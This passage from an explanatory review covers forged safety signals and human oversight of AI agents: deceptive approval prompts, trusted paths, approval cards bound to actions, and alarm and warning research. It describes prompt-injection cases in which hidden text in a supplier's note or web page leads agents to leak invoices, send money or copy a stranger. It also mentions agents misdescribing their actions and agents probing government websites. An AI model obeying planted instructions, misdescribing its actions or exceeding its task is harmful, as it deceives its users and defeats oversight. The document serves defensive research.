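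These companies stand to gain from fewer prompts, since an agent that keeps stopping is less useful and harder to sell. But the statement is also awkward for them, because in making it they admit that a safeguard in their own products is weak.

### Who is responsible for an approved action

The case for holding the user responsible is that the user chose the agent, gave it a task and had the chance to refuse. Often only the user knows whether deleting a folder would be a disaster or the purpose of the task. Wu and colleagues assume that developers are responsible for the actions of the agents they use as well as for the code. Some companies seem inclined to agree. According to Weng, when researchers told vendors that prompts could misdescribe actions, the vendors classed this as outside their threat models, the sets of attacks their products are meant to withstand. They may have reasoned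 that an outsider who already controls the agent has succeeded before any prompt appears.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, employers and users should share the work of oversight, but that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. Companies tell people to double-check without giving them the means to do it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, compares agents with human colleagues. A colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and disciplined, and may have legal duties, but an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless an organisation has assigned that responsibility to someone. In practice, the blame is then likely to fall on the last person who clicked to approve the change.

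Whether a user is to blame for a mistaken approval depends largely on what the user could have found out. Jovchevski and his co-authors argued that a pilot who follows a wrong instruction shows no automation bias if nothing in the cockpit contradicts it. By that standard, a user is careless to accept an openly destructive command but not a convincing false description, because in the second case the user agreed to an action that never took place. The vendor controls how the prompt is made, so it is better placed to prevent that kind of error, for example by tying each approval to the exact action that follows.

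The setup script falls between these two cases, because the prompt names it correctly but does not explain it. A professional could read the script, but doing that for every request would take longer than the work itself, and employers who reward speed know this. The vendor's knowledge also matters, because a company whose own tests show people accepting dangerous commands six times in seven can hardly claim surprise when a customer does the same.

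The strongest defense of the vendors is that many users want this freedom. It would be odd to blame a vendor when people choose to start their sessions in a mode that skips every prompt, but this defense doesn't apply to people who left the prompts on and relied on them.

### Developers as overseers

Companies that train AI models also watch for signs of danger and sometimes stop work when they see one. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. A competitor who wanted time to catch up, or a protester who wanted the work to end, might have reason to fake such a sign.

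An outsider might not need to falsify any record. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent may take a dangerous action: it is too eager to help, misunderstands the situation, follows instructions that somebody planted in what it read, or pursues a goal of its own. The action can look the same in every case. Planted instructions could therefore lead to real misconduct and an accurate log of it, much as a false radio signal on the Polish railways led to real emergency stops. This is an inference about what an outsider could gain and does not rest on a known case.

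Unlike a user facing an approval prompt, a developer can take days to investigate and can rerun the task without the suspect material to see whether the agent behaves the same way. Even if an outsider turns out to be the cause, the pause may have been right, because an agent that strangers can steer so easily is dangerous in itself.

### The missing experiment

The largest gap in this research is the lack of a controlled study of experienced users who face deceptive prompts while working on projects they care about. Such a study would have to compare harmless requests, openly dangerous ones, and dangerous ones described as harmless in the prompt. The researchers could change only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment, so that accepting a request would never cause damage.

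A study would have to record whether people look beyond the prompt, for example by opening the script or checking which files changed, as well as how many requests they approve. If the description is the only evidence, careful and careless readers will accept a good fake equally readily, so approval counts alone would not distinguish them. The study would also have to last for weeks, with very few dangerous requests, because a participant who meets several in an afternoon will start to expect them.

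Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they look harder at unexpected requests, and two-thirds said they are less willing to grant a request that doesn't fit the task. These habits give some reason for concern, because users judge whether a request is expected and relevant largely from the description in the prompt, and a forger would write that description to make the request seem like both.

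Automated checkers are also changing what users see. With Anthropic's checker on, most actions go ahead or fail without a prompt, and a person is asked mainly when the agent has been blocked repeatedly or needs a decision. The remaining prompts should more often be serious. Theory predicts that people will then take each one more seriously, as they do with an alarm that is rarely false. They may also assume that anything the checker lets through is safe, and check less of the agent's work themselves.

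## Defences that make signals hard to fake

A user can read an approval prompt carefully and still approve the wrong action if a forger influenced the text and the user has nothing else to check it against. Designers can reduce this risk by letting only trusted software produce safety signals and by giving overseers evidence that the forger cannot influence.

### A screen that other programs cannot draw

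A program that can fill the screen can copy the Windows sign-in page and record the password the user types. Windows counters this by reserving the key sequence Ctrl+Alt+Del. When the user presses it, the operating system opens the real sign-in page, and ordinary programs cannot intercept the keys. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* calls this a trusted path, meaning a channel between person and machine that other software cannot imitate or alter.

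Permission prompts also need protection against forgery. When a program requests administrator powers, Windows asks the user to approve. While developing Windows Vista, Microsoft moved this prompt to a separate "secure desktop" so that malicious software seeking those powers could not fake the information in it. A program that could draw its own prompt would control the information the user relies on to decide whether to approve the request. Microsoft's *User Account Control* adds that the whole route to the secure desktop must be trusted, because a program that controlled the switch could show a picture of the secure desktop instead.

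The key sequence protects only people who use it. A fake page that asks for the password straight away will fool anyone who doesn't notice the missing step. In the bank experiment, none of the customers stopped when the padlock was missing. Tenable's *CIS MS Windows 7 v3.2.0 Level 1.audit*, a checklist of security settings, argues that people who are used to the secure desktop's dimmed background are more likely to recognise a fake. The bank experiment gives some reason to doubt this. A trusted path also doesn't show whether a request is safe to approve, so a person can still grant administrator privileges to malicious software through a genuine prompt.

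Microsoft also offers a stricter setting that requires a trusted path whenever a user enters a password for Windows. According to Microsoft's *Asking for clear written documentation*, the company never included it in its published security recommendations, and a draft government standard soon dropped it. Even Ctrl+Alt+Del is difficult for some people with physical impairments, who find it hard to press three keys at once.

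### Binding an approval to an action

An accurate prompt does not protect the user if the action can change after the user approves it. Suppose a customer approves a payment of €50 to an electrician, and malicious software then replaces the electrician's account with another. An ordinary one-time code would not prevent this, because the bank would accept the code for either payment.

European payment rules close this gap by tying the code to the amount and the payee. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the payer must see both while approving a remote payment, and that changing either makes the code invalid. The altered payment fails because the electrician's code doesn't match it when the bank checks.

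The rule works only if the customer's screen shows the payment that the code covers. Security engineers call this requirement "what you see is what you sign". Hardware wallets, small devices that authorise transfers of digital currency, meet it by sending the details from a secure chip straight to their own screen, so malicious software on the owner's computer can't alter what the screen shows.

### Consent integrity for AI agents

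Weng applies the same principle to coding agents and calls it consent integrity. A system has it if every consequential action meets four conditions:

- Software outside the agent writes the description, working from the action itself and not from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as the deletion of files or the reading of passwords, even if the command is disguised.
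- The agent cannot draw over the prompt or answer it.
- The approval permits only the action that the user saw.

No software can work out the effects of every command, so no system can fully meet the second condition. Weng therefore sets a weaker goal of marking anything the software cannot explain as "uninspectable" instead of presenting it as safe. A dangerous action that runs without a warning or this mark is a silent approval bypass, and the goal is to have none.

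Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It removes common disguises from a command, reads any local script the command would run, and lists the dangerous effects it finds. This would help with the setup script, since an ordinary prompt shows the script's name but not what it does. The prototype then calculates a digest of the approved command, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the command changes, and refuses to run a command with a different digest. Weng assumes that other software, not the prototype, would protect the screen and force the agent to send its actions through the checker.

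Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands written by other people. GTFOBins lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix tools, and tldr-pages gives examples of their normal use.

| Prototype's response | Misuse (1,330 commands) | Normal use (28,798 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a danger | 30% | 9% |
| Prompt that says "uninspectable" | 60% | 87% |
| No prompt | 10% | 4% |

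The prototype stopped 90% of the misuses, but it also stopped 96% of the normal commands, so the appearance of a prompt alone is no evidence of danger. A prompt that names a danger is more informative, because such prompts were about three times as common for misuse as for normal use. Even so, some of the normal commands carry real risks.

Most unnecessary prompts came from the prototype's short list of trusted tools. The prototype marked 83% of normal commands as uninspectable only because their tools were not on the list. Yet every misuse that passed silently used a listed tool. A longer list would reduce prompts but let more misuse pass silently, the same trade-off as moving an alarm's threshold. The prompt rate could be lower in daily work, because each tldr-pages example was counted once, while developers repeat a few familiar commands. But if most commands still triggered prompts, approval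 fatigue would follow.

Extra checks had already cut the silent passes from 15% to 10%, and Weng expects such improvements to continue but never to eliminate silent passes entirely. The prototype also caught all 22 malicious cases that Weng wrote. Weng gives this result little weight, since an earlier version had also scored perfectly on home-made cases while missing common misuses. The tests involved no live agents and no people, so they don't show whether users would understand the warnings.

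### Approval cards in working software

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a similar defence into a web browser controlled by an AI agent. When the agent is about to submit a form, the browser ignores the button's label and reads the real recipient and amount from the form. It shows them on a card in the browser's own frame, which the web page cannot alter. After the user approves, the browser compares the outgoing action with the card and cancels it if they differ. In one test, a button labelled "Save draft" would have sent 5,000 to a stranger, and the card showed the transfer.

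The test suite had 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without an approval step, in 72% with a prompt that repeated the page's own label, and in none with the card. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card (78%) as without it (80%).

The zero result depends partly on the simulated user in Irshad and colleagues' test, who refused every action that the card marked as high-risk. A real person might approve some of these actions, as most of Anthropic's testers did with plainly dangerous commands. In one attack, the card correctly showed the recipient the user had named, but the web page substituted another after the user approved, and only the browser's final comparison stopped the attack.

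Kodathala and colleagues tested the parts of such a defence separately. In their system, a gateway program runs on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach. The gateway stores the action the agent requests and writes the approval card from it. The user's phone signs a digest of the action, and the gateway then runs its stored copy, even if the agent later sends something different. In simulations, attempts to change or reuse an approval always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session, and always failed against the full system.

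How much the gateway's card helps depends on the approver. When the agent described its actions falsely, 54% of attacks succeeded with a card written by the agent. With the gateway's card, 3% succeeded when a simulated approver compared the card with the task. But the gateway's card also showed the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and 54% of attacks still succeeded when the approver believed that explanation. Removing the box reduced this to 5%.

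Some companies use language models to review agents' requests, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 current models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. In one case, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied it to a stranger. All 15 models approved this based on the agent's description but refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients. With the card, the models refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by placeholders, the rate would have been about 2%.

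A proof in Tamarin, a program that checks security proofs, shows that the gateway runs only what the user approved if three assumptions hold: the user decides from the trusted part of the card, only the user can register the phone, and the page that shows the card is honest. Tamarin finds an attack when any one of these assumptions is dropped. The page must be honest because the phone signs the digest without displaying the action.

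Kodathala and colleagues were able to check eight agent frameworks for this protection, and in four of them the action could change after approval. None of the seven frameworks they tested for flooding limited how many requests an agent could make. Their own system did limit requests, but repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated person who sometimes missed details.

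Binding each approval to one action also does not protect the user from harm that builds up over several steps. A user who has forbidden an agent to share a client list might approve copying the list into a spreadsheet, and an hour later approve sharing the spreadsheet. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that traces where data came from and shows what workflow the next action would complete. In the paper's tests, the ledger sharply reduced unsafe effects when it could block actions.

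*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes having the user sign, in advance, a mandate that lists what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval, and when the permission expires. The user would see fewer prompts, but one careless signature could permit many actions. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar risk when they added an "allow similar" option to their card. For attempts to send data to a new recipient, the option raised the attacker's success rate from 30% to 70% when the simulated approver was careless, but cut it from 20% to zero when the approver was fairly attentive.

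### Signed navigation signals

Sensors can also digitally sign the data they send. A satellite-navigation receiver needs a message from each satellite giving its position, and it measures how long the signal took to arrive. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, now signs these messages through a service called OSNMA.

A Galileo satellite sends its data with a tag that Galileo calculated from the data and a secret key, and it sends the key later. The receiver confirms that the key belongs to Galileo, recalculates the tag and compares the two tags. By the time a forger learns the key, Galileo has stopped using it for new messages. The receiver needs a roughly correct clock to tell whether a message arrived before its key was released. Spoofing can change a clock, so the time should come from a source other than the satellite signal.

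The first plans for Galileo's OSNMA date from 2013, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Public testing with live signals began in November 2021. EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations* reports that performance met or exceeded expectations, though EUSPA, the EU's space agency, runs the service and has an interest in its success. Testing ended in June 2024 with a trial of replacing and revoking keys, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo is getting ready for the upcoming OSNMA operational declaration*. The service became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has been required to have a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that can check the signatures.

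Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) has so far done little for airline crews who hear false "pull up" warnings. Standards bodies are only now adding it to the requirements for civil aviation receivers. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* describes this as a first step towards adoption. OSNMA does not yet authenticate GPS data, although its operators plan to add this, and it does not protect against jamming.

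A valid signature proves where a message came from, but the receiver can still draw a false conclusion from that message. OSNMA signs the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) describes how a receiver can get genuine Galileo messages with false timing, accept every signature and still calculate the wrong position.

A second service, the Signal Authentication Service, is meant to protect the distance measurement as well. In December 2025, Galileo began encrypting the necessary signal on some satellites for internal tests, and it planned to do the same on nearly all satellites during 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*.

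Any sensor can sign a false reading. If somebody warms a thermometer by hand, for example, it will sign the wrong temperature. Stuxnet was built to replay earlier, genuine readings at Natanz, and a signature alone would not have exposed them. Each signed reading therefore also needs a time or a running number, so that the display can reject repeats. The sensor itself has to do the signing, because an intruder who has taken over a controller could make it sign anything.

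### Two displays and one sensor

An overseer needs a second source, one that the same attacker cannot reach, to discover that an authentic reading is false. Two sources that share a component may not be enough.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a storage tank is dangerously full, then sees that both of its level displays read normal. If the tank is too full, there is a 10% chance that an intruder has made any given sensor read normal. If each display has its own sensor and the chances of tampering are independent, there is a 1% chance that the intruder has faked both. By Bayes' rule, the remaining risk is (10% × 1%) ÷ [(10% × 1%) + 90%], or about 0.11%.

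Now suppose both displays use the same sensor. The intruder needs to falsify only that sensor, so the chance that both displays are wrong is 10% and the remaining risk is 1.1%. The second display does not reduce the risk, but an overseer who believes it has its own sensor will underestimate the risk tenfold.

| Arrangement | Chance that both displays hide a full tank | Risk when both read normal |
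|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, nothing shared | 1% | 0.11% |
| Two sensors, one shared cable | 3% | 0.33% |
| One sensor | 10% | 1.1% |

The middle row uses an assumed 2% chance that the intruder controls the cable. That chance triples the risk, because an intruder who controls the cable can falsify both readings at once. The displays look identical in all three arrangements, so the overseer can't discover the shared part by comparing them. An engineer could check for a shared sensor by disconnecting one sensor during maintenance and seeing whether both displays react.

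Identity checks can involve the same mistake. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers attacked AI agents to find their weaknesses. Two agents correctly distrusted an email that claimed to come from their owner, but then asked the owner's chat account to confirm the owner's identity, even though that account might also have been compromised. For the same reason, adding a one-time code to a password gives no extra protection against a forger if the user types both into the same fake page.

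In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, approval on a phone worked no better than approval through a trusted display on the agent's own computer, apart from one difference caused by the "allow similar" option. But the simulated attacker never took control of the computer's display, which is the situation where a phone would help.

When two sources disagree, the overseer knows something is wrong but may not know which to believe. An intruder who controls only one source can't hide a danger, but can create disagreements until people get used to them. The drone operators could trust the camera over the map, but even they missed some real attacks.

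### Oversight as a system to protect

These defences each protect one signal or decision. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attacker could do to the whole arrangement by which people oversee an AI system. It uses threat modelling, a standard method in which engineers map how information moves through a system, list what needs protection, look for threats and choose countermeasures.

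Their list of assets includes passwords, user data and four conditions that earlier research identified as necessary for effective oversight. An attack on the overseer's understanding or motives therefore counts as a security problem, like the theft of a file.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a threat | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | The overseer understands the system and the effects of stepping in | Hidden changes to how the AI behaves | Transparency, simulated attacks |
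| Causal power | The overseer can change or stop what the system does | Traffic that floods the overseer's network | Network management, intrusion detection |
| Self-control | The overseer controls their own actions | Someone acts with the overseer's stolen login | Training, encryption, intrusion detection |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to do the job properly | Bribery | Training, transparency, simulated attacks |

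A forged signal mainly undermines epistemic access, the overseer's understanding of what is happening. At the Israel Electric Corporation's laboratory, the operator was willing to help and had working controls until the first command, but misunderstood the state of the network. An overseer can also know exactly what is wrong but be unable to act, as when a network flooded with traffic blocks the stop command.

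Ditz and colleagues illustrate the method with an eye clinic where AI helps doctors interpret retinal scans. If an attack disables the clinic's network, the scanner can still examine emergency patients, but doctors lose the tools they need to oversee the AI properly. The clinic could let only registered devices connect to its equipment and forbid staff from leaving patients alone with it. Banning all external devices would be safer but might make the equipment unusable.

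The doctors in this example both use the AI and oversee it. A doctor who made a mistake with the AI's help might have to expose that mistake to oversee the AI properly, so Ditz and colleagues recommend sharing oversight among several people.

Ditz and colleagues describe their countermeasures as a minimum and leave testing their effectiveness to future research. They also do not estimate how likely or damaging each threat is, which a clinic would need to know before deciding what to pay for. The six general countermeasures do not include a trusted path or an independent second channel. Encryption would protect a retinal scan on its way to the doctor, but if a patient had tampered with the scanner's input, the doctor would still receive a false image.

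### Cost, and the objection about emergency stops

These defences need little computing time. Weng's prototype analyses a command in about 0.06 milliseconds, and the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues checks a phone's signature in 3.4 milliseconds. Replacing equipment and managing keys take far more effort. Galileo took 12 years to get from its first plans to an operational service, and each receiver still needs suitable software. Authentication also adds a wait before a receiver has a position it can trust, and *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) is one attempt to shorten it.

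A more serious objection is that authentication can delay or block a genuine emergency stop. A train at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 9 centimetres in the 3.4 milliseconds that a signature check takes. If a track worker needs ten seconds to enter a password, the train travels about 280 metres in that time. The worker may also forget the password in an emergency, or the person who needs to stop the train may never have had one. In the terms of the German threat model, requiring authentication for a stop command protects the system's integrity but reduces its availability and the overseer's causal power.

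Engineers can avoid most of the delay by authenticating the equipment in advance instead of the person during the emergency. A railway radio that already holds a valid key can sign a stop command as soon as a worker presses the button. A stolen radio would still work until the railway revoked its key, and an expired or damaged key could block a real warning. If the train accepted unsigned commands whenever a check failed, a forger could stop it by sending a command without a signature.

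Another option is to let anyone stop the system but require authentication to restart it or silence its alarm. This suits machines that are safe when stopped, such as a factory press. Outsiders could still cause disruption by stopping the system, as pranksters did on Poland's railways, but they couldn't forge a command to restart it or silence its alarm.

A railway could also end an unsigned stop after a few minutes unless an authorised person confirms it. In the earlier example of 400 false stops a year, cutting each delay from 15 minutes to three would reduce the total delay from 20,000 passenger-hours to 4,000. However, a train might restart with a car still on the crossing because the only person who had seen the car could not reach anyone to confirm the stop. The driver would therefore have to proceed slowly enough to stop within the distance they could see.

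## Defences that help people judge signals

Authentication can't stop every false reading, so overseers still have to judge the signals they see. Researchers have tried to help them by redesigning warnings, reducing the number of alarms, making people think before they see a machine's answer, and telling them that machines make mistakes. The evidence is strongest for changes to the warnings and weakest for measures that only inform people. Nearly all of it concerns faults and unintentional errors, so it may not fully apply to forged signals.

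### Warnings that people keep noticing

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser could not confirm that a website was genuine, Chrome users continued past the warning about 70% of the time and Firefox users about 33%. For warnings about malicious software, the figures were about 23% and 7%. The study contradicted a common belief that people ignore security warnings whatever they look like.

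Design doesn't explain the whole gap between the browsers. People choose their own browser, so cautious people may have preferred Firefox. Firefox also remembered which websites a user had already accepted and didn't show that user the same warning again. Continuing past a warning was not always a mistake, because many of these warnings came from legitimate websites with faulty settings.

To study why people stop noticing warnings, Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning and kept falling after that. It fell less with polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

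Their later work, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed people for longer. In a five-day scanner experiment, attention declined over the week but partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their own phones saw warnings about what each app could access. They heeded the warnings less over time, but those shown changing designs heeded them more than those shown the standard one.

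Drongos also keep their false alarms working by changing the call, so varying a warning's design does not by itself protect against forgery. It may even help a forger, because people who expect a warning to look different each time have no familiar appearance to compare with a fake. A designer could reduce this risk by varying the warning inside a fixed frame that other programs cannot draw.

### Fewer alarms

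A control room can also preserve operators' attention by sounding fewer alarms. The usual limits for industrial plants come from ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles the figures from both.

| For each operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
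| New alarms in ten minutes, plant stable | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes, plant upset | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms lit for about a day or longer | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The guide advises plants to start with "bad actors", the few alarms that sound often and needlessly. If that isn't enough, engineers should review whether each alarm is needed. The control room at Three Mile Island, which never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, would probably have failed the last test in the table.

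The limits are based more on experience than on experiments. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, the suggested figures come largely from the companies on the committees that wrote the documents. The table uses figures from the third edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems*, but EEMUA published a fourth edition in November 2024.

Strobhar and Harvey's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, in Chemical Processing, describes two experiments with a pipeline simulator at Louisiana State University. Students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They spent an average of 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At that pace, the 30 alarms that arrived every ten minutes took about 13 minutes to handle,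 so a queue formed. The operators kept up with the urgent alarms by spending less time on the others.

Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the industrial limits are conservative, but their operators only had to answer alarms, while real operators also run the plant. The experiments also measured speed, whereas an overseer who faces a forged alarm needs time to question whether it is real. Real plants often exceed the limits. Strobhar and Harvey cite a survey of 37 operator stations that found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, which counts as poor in the table.

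A hospital study provides some evidence that people answer a larger share of alarms when there are fewer. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 participants who used a patient monitor's default alarm thresholds with 15 who used thresholds adjusted to the patient. The second group had fewer alarms and answered a significantly larger share of them. That share alone doesn't show whether the adjusted thresholds missed anything dangerous.

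A low alarm rate also makes forged alarms easier to notice, though it does not stop a forger from sending them. Ten forged alarms in an hour would stand out in a plant that normally has six, but could pass unnoticed in one that normally has 60.

### Alarms that state how sure they are

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as "possible leak" and "almost certain leak", so that people can save their full response for the strongest warnings. Earlier research had suggested that three levels could improve decisions. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, compared an on-off alarm with three-level and four-level alarms.

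A related experiment, *Do we really need more stages?*, found that a simpler change, raising the threshold of an on-off alarm, could work as well. Participants used one of several alarms while doing a second task. Both a four-level alarm and a high-threshold on-off alarm helped people tell danger from safety better than a low-threshold on-off alarm did. People with the high-threshold alarm missed the fewest dangers, although the alarm itself missed more than the low-threshold one.

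The pump example shows how this can happen. With its original threshold, the pump's alarm catches 95% of overheatings, but only 8.7% of its alarms are real. An overseer who matches probabilities answers 8.7% of the alarms, and so responds to about 8% of all overheatings. With the stricter threshold, the alarm catches 79% of overheatings, and half of its alarms are real. The same overseer answers half of them, and so responds to about 40% of all overheatings. An overseer who answers every alarm would respond to more overheatings with the original threshold, so the best threshold depends on how people respond to alarms.

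A forger can also fake the confidence level of a likelihood alarm. If the level marked "almost certain" has nearly always been right, people will obey it with little hesitation, and a forger who can produce any reading can trigger it. The label describes only how reliable the sensor is when nobody tampers with it.

### Deciding before the machine answers

People tend to rely less on a machine if they have to think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that require this. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Others got the suggestion at once, with an explanation.

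The cognitive forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with the explanations. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject the safest one. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort, which suggests that the designs help least when people are least inclined to check.

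The same effect may partly explain why wrong advice did less harm to Rainey's radiographers, who answered first, than to the radiologists in the mammography experiment.

Deciding before seeing a signal takes time and requires something to decide about. A doctor can read a scan before turning on the software, but a pilot who hears "pull up" near the ground has no time to form an independent opinion. An operator also can't guess the state of a pump every minute in case its alarm is about to sound. The method may suit approval prompts better. A prompt could show the command and have the user predict its effect before revealing the agent's description, though people who click through a prompt every ten seconds would probably hate the extra step.

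### Telling people that the machine makes mistakes

A company can easily add a warning about AI errors to any product. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings in three experiments with the same invented medical task. Participants looked at tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and had to say whether a patient had a disease. The correct answer depended on which colour was more common. An AI label beside each of the first 60 samples recommended an answer, which was wrong for ten samples, all with the same mixture of colours.

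In the first experiment, each of the 175 students read either that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about accuracy. The other two experiments had 198 and 243 participants, recruited online, some of whom read a general message that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased.

| Errors where the AI was wrong | With a warning | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 ("20% wrong") | 13% | 29% |
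| Experiment 2 (general message) | 17% | About 30% |
| Experiment 3 (same general message) | 32% | 35% |

The general message worked in the second experiment but had no significant effect on AI-assisted decisions in the third, which used the same task. Another group in the third experiment worked without AI and made errors on only 4% of the same samples. The AI therefore made people about eight times as likely to get an easy question wrong, with or without a warning.

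The wording of the accuracy information in the first experiment may matter too. Students who read "80% correct" made errors on 20% of these samples, which put them between the other two groups, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant. Even the students who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those given no information only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, when the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more.

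In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made errors on 24% of the relevant samples after the AI was switched off, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who never had the AI. The researchers conclude that the warning protected people from adopting the AI's mistake as their own. The evidence is indirect, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. Only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the people who never had the AI.

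Ignorance of the AI's error rate doesn't explain the results. In the first experiment, the students without information guessed that 22% of the recommendations were wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's guess. Yet the uninformed students followed the wrong recommendations most often. Skitka's students had also underrated their aid and still relied on it too much.

### Practice with failure

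People may learn more from seeing a machine fail than from reading that it can. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI make mistakes early on followed it less afterwards. For this reason, they kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples in their own study, so that an early failure would not obscure the effect of the warnings. They also note that a bad first impression could make people avoid a useful system.

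Airports give baggage screeners regular practice with software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. One reason is that people overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools among other objects in images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did.

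Planted images make danger seem more common, and the feedback lets screeners learn from their misses, which few plant operators can do. But the tests could also teach screeners to assume that any bomb they see is fake. If an airport plants an image in one bag out of 50 and a real bomb appears once in many millions of bags, practically every bomb a screener sees will be a test. Screeners have to treat each one as real until a software message identifies it as a test, and an outsider who could fake that message could convince them to dismiss a real bomb.

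The dangerous command that Anthropic inserted into its testers' sessions was effectively a planted test, though Anthropic used it to measure the testers rather than train them. A coding tool could occasionally show users a harmless fake request and tell them when they had approved it, but it is unknown whether this would make them more careful or just more annoyed.

The evidence on training pilots with forged signals is mostly opinion. Nearly all the airline pilots in the simulator study thought such training would be valuable. But almost all of those who obeyed the first false terrain warning disregarded the second. This should concern trainers, because nobody tested whether those pilots would have obeyed a real warning on the next approach.

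### Rules written in advance

People who use an AI agent could avoid frequent approval prompts by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. In Yan's experiment, one group of participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could allow each kind, forbid it, or have the agent ask every time. The other groups approved each action separately or had an AI reviewer that approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants.

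The rules made protection worse. About 60% of the agent's excessive actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% when people judged each action separately and 46% with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules than with separate judgments (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference between the rules and the AI reviewer was smaller and was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

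Participants rarely used the rules to allow or block actions automatically. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Most excessive actions therefore led to a prompt, and participants approved two-thirds of these. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead did so automatically.

The higher approval rate is hard to explain. People who had forbidden a kind of action never saw prompts for it, which removed the more cautious participants from some of the comparisons, but this can explain at most part of the difference. When the agent wanted to post publicly that the user was travelling, 15 of the 31 people with rules who saw the prompt approved it, compared with seven of the 34 who judged every action. Even if the other four people with rules would all have refused, their group's approval rate would have been 43%, twice the other group's 21%. Perhaps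 people who had set up rules felt that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan put all the later recruits in the group with rules instead of assigning them at random.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. They saved an average of 13 seconds after subtracting setup time, which could be due to chance. Longer use might save more time. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so their sense of control did not indicate how well they were protected.

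Rules also need software that can tell which kind of action the agent is about to take. Yan tested a language model that sorts an agent's tools by reading their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model failed to block 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The test used only honest descriptions, not misleading ones written by an outsider.

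### Showing consequences instead of commands

Users may judge a request better if the approval prompt describes the action's consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests this with scenarios, in some of which an outsider has influenced the agent. In one, a user wants to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt is accurate but leaves out the fact that the file contains the raw invoices.

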